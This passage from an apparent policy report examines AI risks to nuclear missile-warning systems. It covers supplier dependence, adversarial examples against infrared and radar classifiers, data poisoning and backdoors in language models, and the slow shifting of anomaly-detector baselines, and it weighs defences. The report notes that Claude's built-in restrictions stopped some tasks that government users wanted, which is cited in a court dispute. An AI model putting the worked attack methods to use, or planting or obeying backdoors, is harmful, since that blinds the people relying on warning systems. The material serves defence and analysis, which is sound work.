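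Delaying updates is also risky. Chatham House recounts that in 2009 a virus spread through the French navy's internal network after staff had failed to install Microsoft updates, and Eberly describes the flaws at Kansas City as unpatched. Operators therefore need a fast route for urgent repairs and a slower one for new features. They should also keep the previous version ready in case an update causes problems.

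Some of these methods transfer poorly to AI. An outside team would need all the training data and a lot of computing power to reproduce a large model, and small differences in the order of calculations could still produce different weights. Inventories transfer better if they include the datasets, the labelling contractors and any pretrained model. Listing the pretrained model matters when a government buys two classifiers as backups for each other, because both suppliers may have started from the same one.

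### Dependence on a few AI companies

A government can also become so dependent on one AI supplier that it struggles to leave. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model available in the US military's classified systems in February 2026, and that a senior official complained about how hard it would be to disentangle. An official told Defense One (2026) that if a command trains one company's model on the command's own combat data, that model will outperform a rival's. A command therefore loses more by switching the longer it has trained one company's model.

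The official's complaint came during a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In its internal justification, it warned of a "black box" that might contain backdoors. In August, Lin ruled one designation unlawful and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

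The following month a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge argued that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not a supply chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The August ruling against the first designation remained in effect.

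In nuclear command, a model that refuses a task threatens availability, but its user can see the refusal and turn to another tool. The user may never notice a backdoor, which threatens integrity. Operators can prepare for refusals by testing the exact version of the model they will use and by practising without it.

A sudden ban can also interrupt work. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI. Yet a ban may not remove a supplier's influence. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports the government's position that the designation Lin later overturned would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. An inventory that lists only finished components would not show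 that Claude had been used this way.

Avoiding commercial AI altogether has drawbacks too. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, list stronger supply-chain attacks among the nuclear threats AI might create. They still want closer partnerships with AI companies because they think the government has too little access to the most powerful models.

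### American rules on AI suppliers

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act of December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy against threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report the gaps to Congress by 31 August 2026.

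US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers counterfeit parts, poisoned data, insiders and theft. The Pentagon must impose the resulting requirements on its AI contractors. The framework must protect model weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate models. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and control. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

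Other sections of the act ban Chinese and Russian AI systems, naming the Chinese company DeepSeek, and create a team to assess AI models across the department, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A ban by country is harder to enforce against a model with a false or incomplete record of its origins than against one from a known supplier.

These rules are in tension with the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy* describes a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for staged updates, particularly in a system as sensitive as missile warning. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a new board can also waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. The board can't waive the act, but the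 act leaves most of the technical details to the Pentagon, and it is less clear whether the board could waive those.

Sections 1512 and 1513 are broad enough to cover AI in the Pentagon's part of nuclear command, though neither mentions nuclear command explicitly. Both are written for the Department of Defense, but NNSA, the agency exposed through both SolarWinds and SharePoint, is part of the Department of Energy.

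## False sensor signals and inputs crafted to fool classifiers

An adversary can also deceive a warning system without entering its network or tampering with its parts. Sensors take in whatever heat or radio energy reaches them, so anyone who can change that energy can try to change what the operators see. An adversary might jam the sensor, send it a false signal, or use a decoy, which is a real object made to resemble something else. They might also craft an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it.

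Decoys and jamming are about as old as radar, and they can mislead people, hand-written rules and learned classifiers. An adversarial example exploits the particular rule a classifier has learned, and a person looking at the same data might notice nothing odd.

### What each deception requires

To build a decoy, an attacker must know which features the sensor measures, such as size, heat or movement, and put an object with similar features where the sensor will see it. In missile defence, the usual decoys of concern are light objects that a missile releases alongside its warhead. In space they follow the same path as the warhead because there is no air to slow them, and telling them apart takes a radar with fine resolution. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) notes that the United States built its Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska for this. To save money, it chose a frequency band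 with about a third of the range resolution of the band that specialists usually consider necessary.

Such decoys cause more trouble for interceptors than for early warning. They don't conceal the launch, because satellites can detect the missile's motor before the missile releases them, but they may make an attack look larger than it is. It would be hard to raise a false alarm with a decoy alone, because it would have to give off as much heat as a rocket motor and climb like a missile. Watching objects for longer helps the defender tell decoys from warheads, since light decoys slow down sooner when they meet the atmosphere.

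Jamming a radar takes less knowledge than spoofing it. A jammer transmits noise on the radar's frequency, so its operator mainly needs enough power and a position from which the signal reaches the antenna. The noise can hide a target, but it is also a sign that someone is interfering.

Spoofing a radar is harder, but it is the more plausible way to cause a false alarm. The attacker's equipment has to record the radar's pulse and send back an altered copy, so that the radar registers an object that isn't there or puts a real one in the wrong place. To do this, the attacker must know the pulse's shape and timing. A radar can resist by varying its pulses unpredictably. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of defences, cites work on this approach. Infrared satellites don't send out pulses for an attacker to copy, so a false signal would have to come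 from a real source of heat or light in the satellite's view.

To craft an adversarial example, an attacker needs a copy of the classifier or a substitute that makes similar mistakes. They must also control enough of the input to change the classifier's score, and the change has to survive the atmosphere and the sensor's processing. In principle, such an input could hide a real launch or cause a false alarm. Hiding a launch is more plausible because the attacker owns the missile and can alter it, whereas a false alarm requires faking convincing signs of a launch. Dual phenomenology, which checks warnings against two independent types of sensor, limits the damage in both cases.

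### How small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it choose a wrong answer. In every network they studied, they found such changes that people could hardly see. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. The adversarial changes were far smaller, yet the network misclassified every digit altered that way.

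A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Such a classifier calculates a score:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, and w is the list of weights, one for each input, that the classifier learned in training. To compute w·x, the program multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The constant b moves the score s up or down. Suppose the classifier reports a missile when s is above zero and background when s is below zero.

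Now suppose an attacker can shift each input up or down by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, they raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. Each shift then adds ε times the absolute value of the weight, which gives:

largest change in s = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 10. If ε is 0.5, the attacker can move the score by 5, because each input contributes about 0.005 and all the contributions have the same sign. This turns a score of −3 into +2, and the classifier reports a missile in what is only background. The opposite shifts would turn +3 into −2 and hide a real missile.

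Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, the score typically moves by only about 0.16.

By the same arithmetic, the attack depends on knowing the weights and controlling enough of the inputs. Without the weights, the attacker has to guess which way to shift each input. If 70 per cent of the guesses are right, the score rises by only 2, from −3 to −1, and the attack fails. More than 80 per cent would have to be right for it to succeed. An attacker who knew every weight but could alter only half of the inputs would raise the score by 2.5 and would also fail.

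A brightness shift of 0.5 would be invisible in an image whose values run from 0 to 255 but obvious in one whose values run from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, partly because engineers design them that way to make training easier. Their method shifts every pixel by the same amount, making each one brighter or darker depending on which increases the network's error. In a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, shifting each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, though people could still read the digits.

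Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes linearity as one of the most widely accepted explanations, but points to experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable. Another explanation is that models rely partly on patterns that do help to separate the categories but that a small change can destroy. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small change is enough to alter a linear classifier's decision if the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights. A large number of inputs therefore makes adversarial examples more likely but does not guarantee them.

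An attacker without access to a secret military model could build a substitute and craft inputs to fool it, but the attack would work only if those inputs also fooled the real model. Szegedy and colleagues found that inputs made to fool one network often fooled another, even when the two had learned from different images. When they tested each model on examples made for the others, it misclassified between 2 and 87 per cent of them. The attacker would not know in advance where in that range the real attack would fall.

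### Experiments on infrared images

In digital experiments, researchers can change any pixel in the image file, while in physical experiments they change an object and record it with a real sensor. Physical experiments are more informative about warning systems, because an attacker outside the network cannot edit the image file.

In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern of warm and cold patches to hide a person from programs that find pedestrians in thermal images. Most of them work at China's National University of Defense Technology. In digital tests, the pattern defeated one widely used detector in 81 per cent of cases and the others at rates ranging from 24 to 86 per cent.

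They then made the pattern out of aluminium foil and insulating tape and had people wear it. It worked in 94 per cent of cases indoors, 82 per cent against vegetation and 53 per cent in a city. A version tuned to vegetation worked in 91 per cent of cases there, but only 31 per cent in the city. To get round this, they built a panel of 24 cells that can change how much heat they give off, so that the wearer could switch patterns. The panel reached 82 per cent against vegetation and 56 per cent in the city. The background made a large difference even with a cooperative subject a few metres from the camera.

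The alarm threshold can matter even more. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut foil-covered insulation into a shape that a computer had optimised against a known detector. A person carried it towards the camera, from 45 metres away to 15. The attack succeeded when the detector's confidence score fell below the threshold for reporting a person.

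| Distance from camera | Success at threshold 0.5 | Success at threshold 0.3 | Success at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The shape lowered the detector's confidence but rarely eliminated it. An operator who set the threshold at 0.1 would still have seen the person about nine times out of ten. Yong and colleagues found that some earlier attacks were far more sensitive to the threshold. In a digital test, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 cut one attack's success rate from about 95 per cent to 10 per cent. Success rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, and hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

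A warning centre could also lower its threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. An adversary might therefore do some harm without hiding any missiles, if fear of such attacks led the defender to accept more false alarms.

Most of these attacks only try to stop the detector from recognising something. Raising a false missile alarm would require a targeted attack, which produces one particular wrong answer. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes a practical targeted attack that uses near-infrared light, which is just outside the visible range and different from the heat that thermal cameras record. It worked in digital and physical tests, and existing defences did not stop it. A detector built to spot this specific attack scored up to 99 per cent on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but a defender wouldn't normally know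 which attack to prepare for.

### Experiments on radar and satellite images

The evidence on radar is weaker because it comes almost entirely from simulations. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft or satellite combines many echoes into a detailed picture of the ground. They simulated placing metal reflectors on and around military vehicles to make a classifier misidentify them.

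Four reflectors, placed without knowledge of the radar's viewing angle, fooled the classifier 69 per cent of the time. Reflectors in random positions fooled it only 7 per cent of the time, so the effect came from the classifier's particular weaknesses and not just from the extra bright spots. Knowing the exact viewing angle raised the success rate to 99 per cent. Using eight reflectors raised the rate for an unknown angle to 82 per cent, but required more work and made the target more conspicuous.

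Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on synthetic aperture radar. Their simulation left out radar shadows and assumed that the attacker could position every reflector precisely. If the vehicle moved, someone would have to readjust the reflectors.

Other researchers want to deliver the altered input by radio, which would combine jamming with an adversarial example. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed an attack on radar images to resemble the effect of electronic jamming, but they present its physical use only as a strong possibility. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) deals with networks that identify the type of jamming a radar faces. An attacker would hide a small change inside the jamming signal so that the network misidentifies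 the jamming and the radar may lose its target. The change must survive the receiver's processing, which strengthens signals that match the radar's own pulse, and must work on a network the attacker has never seen. The paper describes both requirements as central obstacles for existing methods.

Ordinary jamming may be a more immediate problem for learned radar classifiers than crafted inputs. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) explains that the target's echo, the jamming and the background noise overlap in the processed signal, hiding the peaks that identify the target. Most existing methods assume clean or only slightly corrupted data. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) states that no effective solution for reliable recognition under jamming was previously known, and proposes a network that uses information about the jamming to help identify the target. An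 attacker may therefore be able to make a classifier fail without knowing anything about its weights.

A false detection can hide something real. Some satellites use deep learning to recognise cloud and send only clear images to the ground, which saves transmission capacity. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) added a pattern to images of cloudless scenes and made a detector report cloud. If this happened on a satellite that filters its own images, analysts on the ground would never receive the picture.

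### Would these attacks work on missile warning?

Nuclear policy writers noticed adversarial examples early. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites them as one reason neural networks were not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) describes a hypothetical attack in which a target-recognition system mistakes an airliner for a military target and its human supervisors don't notice in time. It says that attacks on the software of modern weapons would be relatively easy to carry out and very difficult to detect. It also calls AI's effect on nuclear security largely theoretical, and the later experiments support that judgement better than the claim that such attacks would be easy.

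No adversarial example is publicly known to have been tested on an operational missile-warning classifier, although secret tests may exist. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) likewise reports no known, publicly confirmed satellite incident caused by this kind of attack, and treats the danger as prospective. Any conclusion about missile warning therefore has to come from comparing it with systems researchers have tested, and most of the differences between them favour the defender of a missile-warning system.

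The attacker would probably not have the model. Yong and colleagues optimised their shape against a detector that anyone can download, whereas a government can keep its warning software secret and change it without notice. An attacker might still steal a copy or build a substitute, and the substitute would be a better guide to the real model if the government's supplier had started from a public pretrained one. The attacker could also launch a test missile, but the other side would not disclose the score its classifier gave.

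An attacker outside the network also controls far less of the data, because they can change only the scene that a satellite observes, not the value of each pixel in its image. A missile seen from orbit may cover only a few pixels, which leaves little room for a pattern. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), another study of wearable cold patches, kept only pedestrians more than 120 pixels tall because training and testing became unstable on very small targets. Chen and colleagues observe that fine stripes and grids blur at long range because thermal cameras have low resolution.

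A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar scenes when nobody is attacking it. Liu, Nie and Fu (2026) report in *RDANet* that existing detectors of small infrared targets often become unreliable when the target's size or the background changes, although many of the targets in such research are much fainter than a missile's exhaust.

A satellite watches a missile climb for minutes while its motor burns, and other satellites may see it from different directions. The attacker's change would also have to keep working as the missile's brightness, position and background changed, and possibly from several angles. The simulated reflectors lost much of their effect when the viewing angle was unknown, and the vehicles carrying them were stationary. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, began to study classifiers that see the same place several times, but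 their experiments were purely digital. There is little evidence on how well a physical attack works over a sequence of observations.

A first strike aimed at destroying another country's nuclear forces would probably involve many missiles. The attacker would also have to hide nearly all of them, because detecting a few could be enough to raise the alarm. If a method had an 80 per cent chance of hiding each missile, and the results were independent, the chance of hiding all ten missiles in a group of ten would be about 11 per cent. The results might not be independent, because identical missiles could exploit the same flaw, but an attacker who relied on this would be risking nuclear war.

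Checking tracks against physics protects better against false alarms than against hidden launches. A real missile has to accelerate within certain limits, and once its motor stops, gravity largely determines its path. A program can therefore reject a supposed missile that jumps from place to place or otherwise doesn't move as a missile would. To pass this check, a spoofer would have to produce a consistent series of false measurements. To defeat dual phenomenology, the spoofer would have to deceive the satellites as well as the radars. But the check can't recover a real missile that a classifier has already discarded as background, because that missile's track never reaches it.

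Machine learning is therefore more worrying in a filter that removes false tracks than in a program that only labels them. The classifier that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 is such a filter. Hays reports that developers are also exploring AI to distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered scenes. If such a filter deletes what it rejects, a single wrong answer could hide a launch, just as a false report of cloud hides a photograph. The designers could instead have the filter lower a track's priority, keep the raw data, and run a separate physics-based detector on it. This would reduce false alarms by less, but an attacker would have to defeat both the filter and the detector.

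## Poisoned training data and manipulated baselines

In data poisoning, an adversary manipulates the examples from which a classifier learns. The adversary can prepare an error this way months or years before an attack, whereas a crafted input has to fool the classifier during the attack.

Anomaly detectors, which compare new observations with a baseline of normal activity, are vulnerable to a related attack. If a detector keeps updating its baseline in service, much of the data it learns from is the adversary's own behaviour. The adversary may therefore be able to shift the baseline by changing how it behaves, without breaking into a computer.

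### How poisoned examples change a classifier

The crudest method is to give random examples the wrong labels, which makes a classifier less accurate overall. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple types of classifier on 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, and mislabelled up to a fifth of them. The accuracy of the worst-affected classifier on digits fell from about 90 to 83 per cent. Another, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Developers would notice a seven-point drop in an ordinary test, so the attack would probably delay a warning programme while they looked for the cause.

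Attackers can also use poisoning to target a single case. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) defines targeted poisoning as an attack that makes a model give one particular image a label of the attacker's choosing. Suppose a warning classifier learns from 100,000 tracks, 50 of which resemble a missile from one launch site, and someone has relabelled those 50 as background. The classifier could get every such track wrong and still lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on correctly labelled test data with the same mix of tracks. Developers can look for this by testing each launch site and missile type separately, if they have enough examples of each.

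A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) traces this research to BadNets, a 2019 study in which Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The resulting models worked normally unless an image contained the patch.

Khan and Abusaqer used the same method on their pictures. The classifiers put 97 to 100 per cent of the stamped test pictures in the attackers' chosen category. Accuracy on unstamped pictures never fell by much more than one point for digits, and fell by at most 3.3 points for clothing. An ordinary accuracy test is therefore a poor way to find a backdoor. But the models were small and simple, and at least 5 per cent of the training pictures carried the stamp. A saboteur might struggle to alter such a large share of a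 guarded military archive.

*Mirage* (2026) deals with a sensor closer to those in warning systems. It describes a backdoor in programs that recognise objects with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The attacker attaches a patch to real objects and leaves their labels correct, so a second team rechecking the labels would find nothing wrong. Defenders would have to examine the recorded objects or find out who supplied the recordings.

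In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), the trigger is a distortion in a transmitted radio signal. The receiver records the poisoned data, so nobody has to edit the signals in its files. But the attack also changes the labels of the affected signals, so an outsider who could only transmit would need another way to corrupt the labels. A defender can make that harder by having staff assign labels from independent evidence.

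### The 250-document study

The best-known measurement of how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

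It took 250 poisoned documents to plant the backdoor in models of every size tested; 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. When the team trained existing models further, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

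It is easy to train a model to produce gibberish, but the gibberish is also easy to notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose their documents before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. Anthropic thinks attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting specific documents into the training data than by the number they needed.

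Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't test whether a backdoor would survive the full process that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to carry out computer commands. In the largest model, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of test requests with one type of trigger, and on about 10 per cent with another. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ability tests.

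Hu and colleagues also tried the weaker trigger with only 2,500 poisoned documents, and the backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. That is ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study, for a much smaller effect. The figure of 250 is therefore a result for one simple behaviour, and can't be used as a general estimate of how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

The study by Souly and colleagues provides even less evidence about sensor models, because it tested only language models, which learn from vast amounts of public text that anyone can add to. A missile-warning classifier would learn from measurements in a restricted archive, where an outsider can't post a radar track. A document also isn't equivalent to a track, so the study can't show whether the number of poisoned tracks needed would stay constant as an archive grew. In a set of 10,000 tracks, 250 poisoned ones would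 make up 2.5 per cent, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding them. The study is more relevant if a contractor builds a warning tool on a pretrained language model, because the tool could inherit a backdoor from text that the contractor never saw.

### Why warning models are a special case

Developers of missile-warning classifiers don't have a large supply of real attacks to train on, whereas a company that filters spam receives millions of real examples and daily reports of mistakes from its customers. Conventional wars provide real launches, but mostly of shorter-range missiles and not on the scale of a nuclear first strike, so developers also rely on missile tests, space launches, exercises and simulations.

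An adversary can influence some of these sources. It decides when and where to test its missiles, how many to fire at once and which flight paths to use, and it can keep a wartime tactic out of every test. The defender runs its own simulations but bases them partly on intelligence about the adversary's weapons, and the adversary can try to falsify that intelligence. The adversary can also watch some of the defender's exercises and learn what the defender expects an attack to look like.

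Each bad example matters more when training data is scarce. Ten misleading launches among a million would probably do little, but ten among 200 make up 5 per cent of the attack examples used to train the classifier. Developers can dilute the misleading examples with simulated launches, but a mistaken assumption in the simulator would then affect thousands of examples.

Simulated data carries another risk even if nobody tampers with it. If all the attacks in the training data are simulated and all the background is real, a classifier may learn to tell simulated data from real data. It would score well in tests that used the same simulator and could miss a real attack.

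Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, produced a similar failure with radar images of military vehicles. They added a barely visible pattern to the background of each image, using a different pattern for each type of vehicle. A classifier trained on these images was right 99.86 per cent of the time on test images with the same patterns, but only 82.18 per cent on test images without them. The same type of classifier had scored about 99 per cent when trained on unaltered images. The classifier trained on altered images had partly learned the backgrounds instead of the vehicles. The researchers could see this by measuring how much each pixel contributed to its decisions, which is easy with their type of model. Developers of missile-warning systems could use such a check to find out whether a classifier relies on the missile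 or on a quirk of the simulator.

Policy writers have worried more about the consequences of poisoned data than about how poisoning works. Johnson and Krabill cite a suggestion from a workshop at the International Institute for Strategic Studies that false data during training could undermine an entire warning algorithm, whereas false data in service might affect only one situation. The backdoor experiments show that such damage can stay hidden, though none of them involved a warning system. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that poisoned data could paralyse decision-makers or lead to unintended escalation. In their tabletop exercise, however, players trusted human advisers more than AI tools. Such distrust would limit the harm from a poisoned model, but it would also lead people to ignore a model that was working properly.

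Because attack data is scarce, one option is to use an anomaly detector, which needs only examples of normal activity. These are often much easier to collect. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help warning staff distinguish normal activity from potential threats in this way. But the adversary can strongly influence what counts as normal.

### Moving a baseline without hacking

Consider a detector that watches one number, such as how many of a country's mobile missile launchers are away from their bases. It keeps a running average, b, as its baseline. After each new reading, x, it moves the average a tenth of the way towards that reading:

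new b = b + 0.1 × (x − b)

In this example, activity is measured in standard deviations, the usual size of its random ups and downs, and the average starts at 0. The detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 above the current average, so an event at 8 would set it off.

Now suppose the adversary keeps its activity 2.9 above the current average. The first reading is 2.9, which is just too low for an alarm, and it raises the average by 0.29. The next is 3.19, which raises the average to 0.58. After 20 updates the average has risen by 20 × 0.29 = 5.8, and only a reading above 8.8 raises an alarm. An event at 8 is only 2.2 above the average, so it raises no alarm.

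Every reading in this example is true. Nobody has broken into a network or faked a signal, so encryption and authentication don't help.

The adversary has to keep raising its activity. If it stayed at 2.9, the average would level off at 2.9 and the alarm point at 5.9, so an event at 8 would still raise an alarm. By the twentieth reading in the example, activity has reached 8.41, higher than the event it is meant to hide. Fielding that many launchers would cost money, and an analyst with a chart of the past year would see the climb at once.

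The adversary would also have to guess the alarm point, but it could leave a wider margin and take longer. If it stayed only 1.5 above the average, it could hide the event after 34 updates without going above about 6.5.

The same method can also cause false alarms. If the adversary kept activity 2.9 below the average for 20 updates, the average would fall to −5.8, and a return to ordinary activity would then raise an alarm. An adversary might do this to wear out the staff or discredit the detector, but the false alarm could provoke the response that a real one is meant to prompt.

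These methods matter most for software that looks for unusual preparations before a launch, and much less for launch detection itself, because a rocket motor is just as hot no matter how many launches came before it. Saltini and colleagues describe American warning alerts as depending on preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, which don't change with recent activity. Public accounts don't show whether any nuclear warning centre uses a baseline that updates itself.

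### Habituation before the 1973 war

People get used to repeated activity too. In 1973, Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises. That spring, Israel responded to signs of war by calling up some of its reserves, at considerable expense, but no war came. In early October, Egypt presented another build-up as an exercise. Israeli military intelligence considered war unlikely until the final hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

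The exercises raised the level of activity that Israeli analysts regarded as normal, much as the rising readings raise the average in the example. The false alarm in the spring also made another mobilisation harder to justify, a constraint that doesn't apply to a simple detector.

But habituation was only part of the failure. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame on military intelligence's assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts who believed this might have dismissed the build-up even if it had been the first. Analysts also had evidence that an exercise didn't explain, such as the sudden departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria shortly before the attack. A warning system that tracks several unrelated signs, each with its own baseline, is harder to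 manipulate because the adversary has to make all of them look routine.

### Experiments with gradual change

Researchers have tested gradual poisoning on anomaly detectors that monitor industrial equipment for sabotage. Much of this work uses recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied a neural network that regularly retrains on new sensor readings. They assumed an attacker who could falsify the readings and knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained. The detector retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm, so the attacker had to change them in small steps. The detector withstood poisoning for all ten attacks they tried from the plant's records.

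*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, published later in 2020, reported a less reassuring result for seven simulated attacks on the same plant. When the detector looked at only two moments at a time, the attacker could hide all seven, usually after fewer than five rounds of poisoning. The two attacks that changed a reading gradually were the easiest to hide. Longer sequences of readings and a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder and stopped some attempts. Longer sequences reduced the detector's overall score by only 2 to 4 per cent, but too low a threshold would cause false alarms.

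In a test on artificial signals, two detectors were harder to poison than one. The attacker needed eight poisoned samples to hide an attack from a detector that looked at short sequences and five to hide it from one that looked at longer sequences, but 62 when either detector could raise the alarm. A warning system might use a similar pair, with one detector comparing today's activity with last week's and the other comparing it with last year's.

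A fixed baseline can still miss slow changes. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted what simulated robots sensed and compared their prediction errors with a baseline recorded beforehand. The detectors almost always caught corruption that grew faster than a certain rate and almost never caught slower corruption. They also missed all corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle, however large the swings. One type of robot often fell over before any detector reacted.

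This is partly because Hong's detectors measured how well a model predicted the next reading. A detector that compared activity directly with a fixed limit, as in the launcher example, should detect large swings. The results show the risk of relying on a single measure. An adversary that could vary its exercises in a regular cycle might exploit the same weakness.

### Defences and their costs

The basic defence against poisoned files is data provenance, a record of where each example came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the source of a model's training data as part of its security, because later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Filtering is a weaker defence, because a filter that misses even a small fraction of the poisoned examples may leave enough for the attack to work. In a warning programme, the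 record could also mark which examples an adversary was able to influence, such as its own missile tests, so that developers could retrain without them and see what changed. But provenance can't reveal a manipulated baseline, because the readings are authentic.

A separate team collects the examples in an independent test set, ideally from other sources. In the radar experiment, the problem showed up only on images without the added patterns. The test team therefore needs its own simulator and files, and has to pay for both.

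Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme values. If nine readings are 0 and one is 50, the mean is 5 but the median, the middle value, is still 0. This works well against a few false readings but does little against the adversary in the launcher example, who controls every reading.

Some detectors also resist contamination better than others. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added recorded attacks to the supposedly normal training data from the Singapore plant, in amounts from 1 to 10 per cent. Of the 11 detectors they tested, those that judge a reading by its closest neighbours deteriorated most, while several simpler statistical methods stayed relatively stable. Performance on clean data did not predict which detectors would resist contamination. A warning centre should therefore contaminate a copy of its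 own data and test each candidate on it before choosing one.

The most direct protection against a moving baseline is to slow it down or hold it constant. For the launcher example, the middle column of the table shows how many updates an adversary needs to hide an event at 8 by keeping activity 2.9 above the average. The last column shows how many alarms occur if activity rises by 5 and stays there for a harmless reason, such as the opening of a new base. It assumes that the detector also learns from readings that raise an alarm.

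| Baseline | Updates needed to hide the event | Alarms after a harmless, lasting rise |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 10 per cent of the way each time | 18 | 5 |
| Moves 1 per cent of the way each time | 173 | 51 |
| Fixed | The event always raises an alarm | Every reading, until staff reset the baseline |

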